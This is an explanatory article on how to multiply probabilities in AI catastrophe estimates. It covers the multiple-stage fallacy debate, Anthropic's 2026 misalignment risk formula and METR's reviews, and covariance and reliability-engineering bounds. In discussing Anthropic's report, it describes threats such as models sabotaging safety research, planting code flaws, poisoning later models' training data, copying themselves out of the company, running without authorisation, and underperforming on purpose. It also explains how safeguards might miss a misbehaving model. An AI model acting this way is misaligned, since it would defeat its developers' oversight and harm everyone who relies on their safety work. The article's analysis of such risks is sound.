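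Yudkowsky took his example from American politics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance of passing all six. By March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

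Yudkowsky identifies three errors behind such estimates. People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook routes to the outcome that skip some of the listed stages. And they prefer to give each stage a middling probability, so adding stages can push the estimate for almost anything towards zero.

To see how much the first error can matter, suppose Silver had been unsure whether Trump was a strong candidate and thought the two possibilities equally likely. Suppose also that a strong candidate would have a 90% chance of passing each stage and a weak one 10%. Trump's chance of passing any stage, considered alone, would be 50%. But his chance of passing all six would be 50% × 0.9⁶, plus a negligible amount for the weak case, or about 27%. That is 17 times the 1.6% found by multiplying six 50% chances. After four successes he would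 almost certainly be strong, and his chance of passing the last two would be 81%, not far from the market odds.

Soares's rule of thumb for the third error is that an estimator who tries to seem reasonably uncertain at each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. By the same rule, a two-factor estimate would end up near 25%.

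Soares's quick guesses for all six premises multiplied to 69%, compared with 77% for three, and he had expected the six-premise figure to be lower. Carlsmith's estimate was slightly higher with six (5.1%) than with three (4.6%), but he had deliberately tried to keep his versions consistent. Neither of these rough comparisons suggests that the number of stages alone could account for the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

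Carlsmith had also restated his argument as a list of ways things might go well. Soares replied that this made survival look too easy, because any one item on the list was enough. He sketched an alternative in which survival requires all of three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If their probabilities are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether all three are necessary, and that there is surely some chance of surviving without the 20 years, for example.

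### How far careful conditioning helps

In principle, the first error does not arise if each probability assumes that the earlier stages happened. The product is then correct however closely the stages are related. In the invented election, the right sequence is 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% for each remaining stage, which multiplies to the same 27%.

Jeff Kaufman gave this answer after Yudkowsky singled out his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) pointed out that all his probabilities were conditional and that he had said so. For example, he thought running a simulated person was unlikely to be too expensive, because a world where the earlier steps had succeeded would very probably have cheap, powerful computers. He also thought only one route to revival was at all likely.

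Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising things having happened and to absorb what they would imply, and he called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He still thought that working through the stages is better than guessing the total, and noted that businesses commonly estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step. That evidence is weaker than it looks for AI, because a business can measure each step among the people who completed the previous one, while nobody has a sample of worlds with misaligned superhuman systems.

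In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith suggests that when a single underlying fact drives several stages, the forecaster should make it a separate premise. In the election example, the forecaster would first estimate whether the candidate is strong, then estimate the stages separately for strong and weak candidates. They would no longer have to guess how surprised they would be by stage four. For AI, Carlsmith's replies propose as premises rapid growth in capabilities, general civilisational incompetence, and the possibility that Yudkowsky "is right about stuff" in general. He doubts that the difficulty of alignment really has much to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds. He thinks those stages are linked mainly through the forecaster's outlook, because someone whose outlook turns out to be wrong about one of them should trust it less on the others.

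He did accept part of the criticism and was considering a new number for premise 5, because worlds with $1 trillion of AI damage might be more likely to end in full disempowerment than he had assumed.

Conditioning does not correct the second error, which is leaving out catastrophes that could happen without every premise being true. Carlsmith acknowledged in the original report that his total is a lower bound for this reason. For example, a developer might deploy a misaligned system by accident, or build one out of curiosity despite weak incentives. Carlsmith doubted that such cases came close to half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If they did make up half, his 5.1% would become 10.2%, still far below 77%.

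Adding up routes can also mislead. As *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out, someone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the probability of each. For example, twenty routes at 3% each add up to 60%, but only 20% if the true figure is 1% each. Addition also assumes that no two routes can occur together. Carlsmith thinks the number of stages should depend on the event, since some events require many things to happen and others don't. His example of an event that does is winning the lottery shortly before being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

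### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The same dispute resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. He listed five things that might prevent it and gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it had failed:

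- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training turns out to be enough to align them (70%).
- Better alignment methods succeed where ordinary training failed (70%).
- Near misses lead people to shut the dangerous systems down (60%).
- The systems are unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80% = 2.6%. The first three multiply to 8.1%, which is the first factor, and the last two multiply to 32%, which is the second. So Bentham's Bulldog, who calls himself a "rosy optimist", is optimistic mainly about alignment. His second factor is higher than the 20% to 25% in Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, but his systems are superintelligent and Carlsmith's need not be.

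Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that this was the multiple-stage fallacy again. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and said he was conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages. Harms answered that saying so does not put an estimator "clear of the danger". He objected particularly to giving each step a generic, uncertain-sounding probability. Someone who assigned a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence to each of the next hundred years, just because 99% sounds reasonable, would get a 63% chance of catastrophe. In that example the long chain exaggerates the risk, because survival requires getting through every stage.

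The third item on the blogger's list shows where conditioning could matter. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably harder than he expected, so better methods are also less likely to succeed. If their chance of success is 35% instead of 70%, the total rises to 5.6%. If a world that has failed twice at alignment is also worse at responding to near misses, so that the 60% becomes 40%, the total rises to 8.4%. These replacement numbers are only illustrations, but together they more than triple the total without changing the first two numbers.

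Harms also names routes that the five stages miss, including a single rogue system among many aligned ones, a gradual loss of human influence, and deliberate misuse. Bentham's Bulldog had accounted for misuse in a separate estimate of about 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment by routes other than misalignment. That is about three times his 2.6% estimate for misalignment, so the 2.6% leaves out most of the total risk he estimates.

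Single numbers remain common, and they tend to be repeated more widely than two-step estimates. CBS News (2026) reported one in September, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, after a colleague of the researcher had resigned over similar concerns. The 25% attributed to Dario Amodei is also a single number, so neither figure shows how much the forecaster should change their estimate if a new system turned out to be misaligned.

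## How does an AI developer apply the split to its own models?

Forecasters such as Carlsmith estimate what AI systems in general will do over decades. A developer assessing its own models has a narrower task, because it already runs them and can test them. Anthropic attempted this in section 2 of its August 2026 risk report. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model for internal use only, which Anthropic calls Model 2, both as they stood on July 15, 2026.

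The threat is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation uses it to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so makes serious harm more likely later. Anthropic treats the risk as the product of the two factors and a third for safeguards, and assesses it separately for three types of misalignment. It describes the factors in words such as "low" and gives no numbers.

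### The formula

Anthropic's formula gives an expected harm, while the forecasters' products give a probability of catastrophe. Expected harm is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. A 1% chance of a disaster of size 100 therefore counts the same as a 10% chance of one of size 10. The total risk is the catastrophic harm to expect from misaligned computations in the two models, after safeguards have done their work. It has three parts:

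Total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + engineered risk

The covered risk is limited to unintended misalignment that causes harm by one of eight routes. A model could put slightly too little effort into all safety research, or undermine particular safety projects. It could plant flaws in code for later misaligned models to exploit, or poison the training data of later models. It could copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, or keep running inside the company without authorisation. It could also undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments.

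Uncovered risk comes from the same kind of misalignment acting by any other route, and engineered risk comes from deliberately engineered misalignment.

Anthropic then divides the covered risk by type of misalignment:

Covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown context-dependent misalignment

The two unknown terms include only severe misalignment. This loses nothing, since misalignment that can't contribute to one of the eight routes adds nothing to the covered risk. Each of the three terms is a product:

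Risk from one type = probability of occurrence × expected harm given occurrence × unmitigated fraction

The first factor is the probability of occurrence. The second is the expected harm multiplied by the unmitigated fraction. The expected harm is what the misalignment would cause if no safeguard stopped it, and the unmitigated fraction is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. In a hypothetical example, a type of misalignment has a 10% chance of existing and would do 200 units of harm without safeguards. If safeguards let through a quarter of that harm, the risk is 10% × 200 × 25% = 5 units.

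The unmitigated fraction is the share of expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent, which can differ greatly from the share of incidents they fail to prevent. Suppose that misalignment, if it occurs, leads to a small incident (10 units of harm) 90% of the time and a large one (1,000 units) 10% of the time. Safeguards stop every small incident and half of the large ones, or 95% of all incidents. But they reduce the expected harm only from 109 units to 50, so the unmitigated fraction is 46%. A developer that counted incidents instead would put the fraction at 5% and understate the risk ninefold.

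### What supports each rating

Anthropic's argument consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several other claims depend on it, but it doesn't contain a rating for any factor. Claims 2 to 6 contain the ratings for the covered risk.

| Type of misalignment | Probability of occurrence | Expected harm given occurrence | Unmitigated fraction |
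| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High (Anthropic has seen examples) | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Low, jointly with harm (Claim 4) | Low, jointly with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 4's single rating for the "expected harm" from context-dependent misalignment most naturally covers the first two factors together. Claims 5 and 6 also need translating, because they are worded as probabilities (catastrophic harm is "likely" or "somewhat likely" to be mitigated), whereas the formula needs a fraction. The probability and the fraction agree only if safeguards stop the worst harm about as well as they stop the rest.

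Anthropic argues that the known misalignment in its models poses a low risk of harm because the models seem to misbehave only to do well at the task they were given, and because it has no evidence of covert misalignment. It acknowledges that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident involving Mythos 5 when the report came out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds the claim reasonable if it covers only active, catastrophic harm, but he worries that Anthropic has weaker grounds than it thinks for its view of why the models misbehaved.

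**Unknown pervasive misalignment.** Anthropic has four lines of evidence that this is very unlikely:

- Earlier, less capable models came from similar training and showed no severe pervasive misalignment. This makes it "unlikely" in the new ones.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave across the board, the results were not subtle. This makes hidden pervasive misalignment "somewhat unlikely", though Anthropic became less confident of this after the Hugging Face hack.
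- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training processes behind these models produced such misalignment without any sign of it during training.
- The alignment assessment, which Anthropic has stress-tested, gave misalignment many opportunities to show. Given its results, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely".

All four lines of evidence concern the same probability, so they combine differently from Carlsmith's premises. As an illustration, let "unlikely" mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 40%, and suppose that someone who began at 50% would reach each of the four figures from the corresponding line of evidence alone. The odds are then 1:4, 2:3, 2:3 and 1:4, which multiply to 1:36, or a probability of 2.7%. Multiplying the four probabilities instead would give 0.64%, which is wrong because they are estimates of one thing, not the chances of successive events.

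That still assumes four separate pieces of evidence. If all four rested on the same observation, the probability would stay near 20%. So "very unlikely" is a fair summary of four moderately reassuring arguments only to the extent that each adds new evidence.

Mowshowitz mostly accepts Claim 3, since people would probably notice misalignment that broad, but he thinks outsiders can hardly judge some of the evidence. He also worries that a company that knows what its assessment will measure will probably end up training its models to do well on it. Anthropic included a review by Claude that raises the same concern about the assessment.

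**Unknown context-dependent misalignment.** The arguments are similar to those for Claim 3 but weaker, because rarer misbehaviour leaves less evidence. Anthropic is less confident in this claim, and Mowshowitz describes the support for it as mostly an appeal to the company's experience. Anthropic also doubts that current models could cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, because a model would have to get many things right.

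This resembles a forecaster's list of stages, and Yudkowsky's objection to such lists also applies here. A model that has completed the first few steps is probably better at this sort of work than its assessors thought.

Anthropic divides Claim 5, on safeguards, into four cases. Three cover use inside the company: reversible harm, irreversible harm, and harm from models that underperform slightly everywhere. Anthropic judges that safeguards are likely to mitigate all three. The fourth case is outside use, where it considers catastrophic harm less likely than from internal use, and mitigation only somewhat likely.

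According to the argument about reversible harm, a model would probably have to try many times to cause such harm. Many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic can see them. The company would probably detect at least one, and would then probably limit the harm.

This argument depends heavily on whether the harm is reversible. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, each with an independent 20% chance of detection. Anthropic then has an 89% chance of detecting at least one. That is a good safeguard if the harm builds up slowly and the company can undo it. But if the first undetected attempt does permanent damage, the relevant figure is the 20% chance of catching the first attempt.

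Anthropic therefore has to address irreversible threats separately. The main ones are a model copying itself outside the company and a model continuing to run inside it without authorisation. Anthropic argues that it would mitigate these threats before they caused harm. Mowshowitz is not convinced that the company can reliably stop future models from copying themselves out, and he sees no reason to assume that the consequences would be mild if Model 2 did so. He also questions the argument about repeated attempts, because the company already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour and a dangerous attempt might not stand out from it.

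Claims 7 and 8 address the uncovered and engineered risks. Anthropic rates both as low and doesn't break either into factors. For the uncovered risk, its argument is essentially that it thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and found these eight routes. For the engineered risk, it argues that inserting a capable hidden flaw without detection would be difficult and that few people would have a motive to try.

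Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7. He finds the list of routes useful but says it can't show that everything else is fine. He compares using it that way to testing a program on examples its makers prepared for. A company's answers to eight risks would be good evidence about its readiness for a ninth only if it had not worked on those eight specifically.

### How words combine without numbers

Ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low" can't be multiplied like numbers, but arithmetic still limits what the result can be. A product of fractions is never larger than its smallest factor, so one very low factor makes a term very low, however high the others are. Splitting covered risk into three gives five terms in total, so their sum is between one and five times the largest term.

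The table below illustrates this with invented percentages for each rating. "Very low" is 2%, "low" is 10%, "somewhat low" is 30% and "high" is 100%. Harm is expressed as a share of the worst outcome. Pervasive misalignment has no harm rating, so the table uses 100%, the most cautious choice.

| Type of misalignment | Probability × harm | Unmitigated fraction | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | 100% × 10% = 10% | 10% | 1% |
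| Unknown pervasive | 2% × 100% = 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Unknown context-dependent | 10% (one rating) | 10% | 1% |
| Covered risk | | | 2.6% |

Two readers could accept all of Anthropic's ratings and still disagree more than threefold about the risk, because they could assign different probabilities to the same word. If "low" means 20% instead of 10%, the known and context-dependent terms each rise from 1% to 4%, since each multiplies two "low" ratings. The covered risk then rises from 2.6% to 8.6%.

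The table also shows that the low estimate for pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on Claim 3, because the harm has no rating and the safeguards have the weakest one. The estimate for known misalignment has more support, since two separate ratings keep it low. Raising the probability in Claim 3 from "very low" to "low" would increase the term for pervasive misalignment from 0.6% to 3%, which is more than the other two terms combined. It would then be pointless to spend much effort refining the estimate for known misalignment.

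The same reasoning applies to the total. A whole risk needs its own scale, since "low" may not mean the same for an amount of risk as for a fraction. Suppose a risk below 3% is "very low" and a risk from 3% to 15% is "low". The covered risk of 2.6% is then very low, which matches the conclusion Anthropic drew from its claims. If the uncovered and engineered risks are both low, at 4% each, the total is 10.6%, which is also low. Reducing the covered risk to zero would still leave a total of 8%.

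The longest and most careful part of the argument could not bring the overall rating down to "very low", because the two terms that received the least analysis set a minimum. Mowshowitz makes this point about Claim 8, which as written puts the total at "low" or above. His point would not apply if Anthropic used "low" more loosely for engineered risk than for the total, and even rough numbers would let readers tell whether it did.

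### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic did raise its overall rating from "very low" to "low", but it gave another reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company attributed the increase to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web takes this to mean that the rating rose because of uncertainty, not new evidence.

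A developer can consistently believe that its argument supports "very low" and still report "low" if the rating is an expected value and the argument might be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the argument is sound and the risk is 2.6%, and a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw and the risk is 30%. The expected risk is then 90% × 2.6% + 10% × 30% = 5.3%, which is "low" on the invented scale. The incidents matter to this rating because they make it more likely that the developer's picture of its models is wrong somewhere, even though they are weak evidence about any one factor.

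Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating. Even if he accepted all of the claims and Claim 8 read "very low", he would still want to call the risk "low" rather than "very low" because the model of risk itself is uncertain. He complains that Anthropic elsewhere concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. In the section on limitations, for example, Anthropic accepts that its models' covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

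### How the formula developed

Several reports came before the formula. In the first, a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) did not multiply probabilities. It used evidence up to August 20 of that year and called the risk very low but not fully negligible.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explained how hard the pilot was to produce. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The pilot took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine representative routes in about 60 pages.

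People who plan safety cases usually discuss three possible grounds for confidence: the model isn't capable of serious harm, it is aligned, or the developer can control it even if it isn't. Bowman found this approach inadequate for today's models. They can already "do a lot of quite scary things" when nobody is monitoring them, so a developer can't rely on incapacity alone. When no single ground is strong enough, a developer has a reason to combine several, as the three-part product does.

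In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, as required by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety commitments. The report again rated the risk very low but not negligible. A broader Anthropic risk report that month set out the argument in numbered claims. Claim 1 covered prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers had found it to deliberately produce coherently or subtly misaligned models. Claim 2 covered the alignment assessment.

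All of this evidence bears on the first factor, and it matches the four lines of evidence for Claim 3 in August quite closely. The main change was in how Anthropic used it. In February, it supported a general judgement that the models lacked dangerous goals and had limited context-dependent misalignment, whereas by August it supported the probability of one specific type of misalignment, and known and context-dependent misalignment had separate terms.

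The April report on Claude Mythos Preview came in between. Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. The verbal scale is so coarse that readers could not tell whether the risk had gone up by a tenth or had tripled while remaining "very low". The move to "low" in August doesn't show how far the risk rose after April either, since it may already have been close to the boundary.

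### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of these reports. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team wrote a second review.

METR disagreed with the company about misaligned reasoning that evaluations would not reveal. This affects the first factor, the probability of misalignment, because good test results lower it by less if a model can reason towards bad ends in ways that no test brings out. The pilot did not treat this problem separately. In the August formula, it falls mainly under unknown context-dependent misalignment, so a reader who shares METR's doubt can raise only that rating. With the invented numbers above, doubling that rating would raise the covered risk from 2.6% to 3.6%.

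Anthropic said it largely agreed with the two reviews but did not endorse every concern in them. It thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, the one from February 11 and a revision it received on March 3. The review process changed the report's argument, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision in content.

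Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but changed none of its conclusions.

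Reviewers who have only the report can check whether the ratings follow from the claims, whether a term is missing, or whether a word changes meaning. The factor ratings also depend on whether the company ran its tests well and described the results fairly, which these reviewers can't check for themselves. METR agreed to the work before Anthropic announced broader access in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms next time. The new arrangement gives six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can't veto their reports.

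### Means, motive and opportunity

METR also assessed this kind of risk, using its own structure, in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report assessed the risk between February 16 and March 16, 2026 of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run inside a company without its authorisation. Rogue deployment is close to one of Anthropic's eight routes, so the report's scope is narrower than Anthropic's, but it covers four developers.

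*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement, groups the six key findings under three headings. "Means" covers the harmful actions that agents could take, "motive" covers why they might try, and "opportunity" broadly covers whether an attempt could succeed in the conditions inside the company. METR tested the companies' internal models, with access to the models' written reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence about how well each company could control its agents.

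The headings correspond roughly to Anthropic's factors. Motive is closest to the probability of occurrence, means to the harm that would follow, and opportunity to the unmitigated fraction. An agent needs all three to do harm, just as multiplying the factors gives a small result if any one of them is small. But the headings can be used without estimating a fraction or adding up types of misalignment, so they are easier to apply to companies that keep different kinds of evidence.

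Sorting risk factors into means, motive and opportunity loses some precision. An agent's ability to hide what it is doing could count as means, since it is a capability, or as opportunity, since it determines whether people would catch the agent. A reader who counted it under both headings would exaggerate its effect. "Motive" also doesn't separate a model with bad aims in nearly everything it does from one that has them only in rare conditions, and much of Anthropic's argument depends on that distinction.

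Combining findings from several companies can also misstate the risk at each one. Suppose that agents at company A have a 60% chance of being capable of a rogue deployment and a 5% chance of succeeding if they are capable and try, while at company B the figures are 5% and 60%. If the agents do try, the chance of success is 3% at each company. Someone who multiplied the highest figure under each heading would get 36%, and someone who multiplied the two averages would get 10.6%, both well above the 3% at either company. METR gave each participant a private report on its own models, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence became public.

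## When is it valid to multiply the two factors?

In the example of companies A and B, multiplying the two averages gave 10.6%, although an attempt had only a 3% chance of success at either company. Both averages were correct, but the product was wrong because the company with the higher figure for one factor had the lower figure for the other. An estimate for a single model can go wrong in a similar way. The estimator doesn't know how well the model's training and safeguards work, so each factor is an average over several possibilities, and the two factors may rise and fall together across them.

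Multiplying P(misaligned) by P(catastrophe | misaligned) gives the probability of both events, as long as the second number assumes a misaligned model. If an estimator instead averages each factor separately over a range of possibilities and multiplies the two averages, the result is correct only if the factors are uncorrelated across the possibilities the estimator considers.

### The covariance term

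Each possibility is a state of the world. In a given state, p is the probability that the developer trains and deploys a misaligned model, and q is the probability of catastrophe if it does, so the probability of both is pq. Since the estimator doesn't know which state is real, the overall risk is the average of pq over all the states, weighted by the estimator's credence in each. This average is usually written E[pq].

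To compare it with the product of the separate averages, write p as E[p] + u and q as E[q] + v, where u and v are the amounts by which a state differs from the average. Multiplying gives

pq = E[p]E[q] + E[p]v + E[q]u + uv

Over all the states, u and v each average zero, so the two middle terms disappear. The average of uv is the covariance of p and q, which leaves

E[pq] = E[p]E[q] + Cov(p, q)

If p and q tend to be high in the same states, the covariance is positive and the product of the averages is too low. If one tends to be high where the other is low, the covariance is negative and the product is too high. If the estimator knows either number exactly, u or v is zero in every state, so the covariance is zero. Multiplying separate averages therefore causes little error when at least one of the numbers is well established, but with AI both are usually very uncertain.

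In an invented example, an estimator is 90% confident that a developer's safety methods work. If they do, p and q are both 0.1%. If they don't, both are 50%.

| State | Credence | p | q | pq |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The methods work | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| The methods don't work | 10% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Average | | 5.09% | 5.09% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 5.09% × 5.09% = 0.26%. The true risk is 2.5%, nearly ten times as high, and the difference of 2.24 percentage points is the covariance. Almost all the risk comes from the state the estimator considers unlikely.

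A weaker link between the factors can also matter. Suppose p and q each still have a 10% chance of being 50% and are otherwise 0.1%, but they no longer always move together. If they are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are high, and multiplying their averages gives the correct risk of 0.26%. If there is a 3% chance that both are high, the risk is 0.76%, about three times as much. Few people could confidently say whether that chance is 1% or 3%.

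### The correct second factor

The identity still holds in the two-state example, but the second factor is 49%, not 5.09%. Out of 10,000 equally likely futures, the methods work in 9,000, and 9 of those have a misaligned model. The methods fail in the other 1,000, and 500 of those have a misaligned model. So 509 futures have a misaligned model, and about 250 of these end in catastrophe. The second factor is therefore 250 ÷ 509, or 49%, and multiplying it by the first factor, 5.09%, gives the correct 2.5%.

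In general, the second factor is the average of q weighted by p:

P(catastrophe | misaligned) = E[pq] / E[p]

A state gets more weight in this average if it is more likely to produce a misaligned model. The state in which the methods don't work has a credence of only 10%, but it accounts for 500 of the 509 futures with a misaligned model, so it gets 98% of the weight.

A security team that estimates how likely its safeguards are to fail, without assuming anything about the model, will arrive at 5.09%. If the team assumes the model is misaligned, it should arrive at 49%, because a misaligned model would be strong evidence that the developer's methods don't work. To reach the second estimate, the team has to revise its opinion of its own safeguards based on something that has not happened, which is the kind of step Kaufman conceded is very hard.

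The adjustment belongs in only one factor. An estimator could instead leave q at 5.09% and multiply it by the probability that the model is misaligned given that safeguards fail, which is also 49%. Adjusting both factors would give 49% × 49% = 24%, almost ten times too high.

A negative correlation between p and q can also make the product higher than the true risk. Suppose two states are equally likely, one with p at 20% and q at 5%, the other with p at 5% and q at 20%. Both averages are 12.5%, so their product is 1.6%, but the true risk is 1% in each state and so 1% overall. This could happen if a developer that distrusted its training took more care with its safeguards.

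Analysts in other fields encountered this problem long before AI developers did. A nuclear plant may have several valves of the same make, and if one has a higher failure rate than analysts think, the others do too. Nuclear analysts call this shared uncertainty state-of-knowledge correlation. Deng (2018) notes that using average failure rates in a plant model gives about the same result as simulating the full range of rates, as long as the simulation omits this correlation. When the correlation is included, the probability that two such valves both fail is the average of the squared rate, which exceeds the square of the average rate by the variance of the rate. The two-state example has the same form, since p equals q in both states.

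The formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence has been used to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure against terrorism. Cox (2008) criticises it partly because it doesn't adjust for correlations among its components. Such correlations can change which risk looks larger. The model in the two-state example is two and a half times as risky as a model for which p and q are both known to be 10%, at 2.5% against 1%. But multiplying the averages makes the second model look about four times as risky as the first, at 1% against 0.26%. A developer that used these products to decide where to spend its safety budget would choose the wrong model.

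### Littlewood and Rushby's theorem

The closest formal precedent for the two-factor estimate is Littlewood and Rushby's work on reactor protection systems that pair a complex channel, A, with a much simpler one, B. Channel B might be perfect, meaning it would never violate the system's critical safety properties, however long it operates. Perfection differs from correctness, which engineers usually judge against detailed requirements that may themselves contain mistakes.

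Let pA be the probability that channel A fails on a randomly selected demand, which is an occasion when the reactor has to be shut down. Let pB be the probability that channel B is imperfect. The proof has three steps:

1. Either channel can shut the reactor down alone, so the system is safe on this demand if A works or if B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect channel B would still work on most demands. Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that it fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
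3. For an assessor who already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two events are therefore independent, and the probability of both is pA × pB.

The system's probability of failure is at most pA × pB. For example, if A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands on average.

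The argument would not work for two channels that both sometimes fail. Some demands are harder than others, so a failure of A suggests that the current demand is hard, which makes a failure of B more likely. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and they fail on the same demands, the system also fails once in 1,000, not once in a million. The exact formula again adds a covariance to the product, but this one measures how difficulty varies between demands, not how beliefs vary between states. Perfection avoids this term because it is a property of the whole design and doesn't depend on which demand arrives.

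Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain the independence with two urns. The first holds a ball for every demand that could arise, with black balls for the demands channel A can't handle. The second holds a ball for every program that channel B's development process could have produced, with black balls for the flawed programs. For someone who knows the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn, drawing one from the first doesn't change the chance of drawing one from the second.

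For someone who doesn't know those probabilities, a black ball from the first urn suggests that the engineering problem is difficult, and therefore that the second urn may also contain a lot of black balls. Real assessors never know the probabilities. Their probability of system failure is at most the average of pA × pB over their beliefs about the two numbers. By the covariance identity, that average equals the product of the separate averages only if their beliefs about pA and pB are uncorrelated. The theorem therefore removes dependence between the events, but the assessor's uncertainty about the two probabilities brings it back.

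### A separate term for being wrong about both

Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such beliefs to be correlated is concern about faults that both channels share, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to do. They deal with it by setting aside a probability C for the case in which such a fault exists. In that case they assume the worst, that A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

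P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P\*A × P\*B

Here P\*A and P\*B are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB, assuming there is no shared fault. Multiplying these averages is valid if C accounts for all the dependence.

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for P\*A and one in 100 for P\*B. Multiplying P\*A by P\*B gives one in 100,000, and adding C brings the total to about two in 100,000. They think an assessor could plausibly put the chance of a shared fault alone at one in 10 million, but they set C 100 times higher so that it also covers any other link between the assessor's beliefs. Their figure for C follows the British practice of claim limits, under which assessors won't accept a failure probability below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, whatever the evidence.

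C also limits what better engineering can achieve. If P\*A and P\*B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000.

In 2005 a shared fault of this kind caused a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for controlling the fuel pumps and used whichever had the better health rating. The one in use had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. Another device independently monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its readings only if both computers had failed. A single mistake in how the computers' health was rated had disabled both the fuel control and the warning. The plane landed safely in Amsterdam.

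In the two-state example, C is 10%, the credence that the developer's methods don't work, so the bound is 10% plus a negligible amount. This doesn't understate the risk, but it is four times too high because it treats misalignment and catastrophe as certain in the bad state, when the probability of each factor in that state is only 50%. An estimator who is willing to estimate those two probabilities can replace C with C × 50% × 50%, which gives the correct 2.5%. Both results are far better than 0.26%.

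In many AI estimates, C is likely to be larger than the product of the two factors. Suppose an estimator puts each factor at 1% if the safety methods work, and puts C, the chance that they don't, at 2%. The product is 0.01%, and the bound is about 2%. Halving either factor would lower the bound by only 0.005 percentage points, so the estimator would do better to look for evidence about C.

### Bounds that need no estimate of dependence

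Choosing C still requires a judgement about how the two beliefs are linked. Littlewood and Povyakalo derive several bounds that use only what the assessor believes about each number separately. They had heard assessors say that they would multiply two pessimistic figures to make up for ignoring dependence, and they worked out how much pessimism is enough. Adding one standard deviation to each average always suffices:

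E[pq] ≤ (E[p] + SD(p)) × (E[q] + SD(q))

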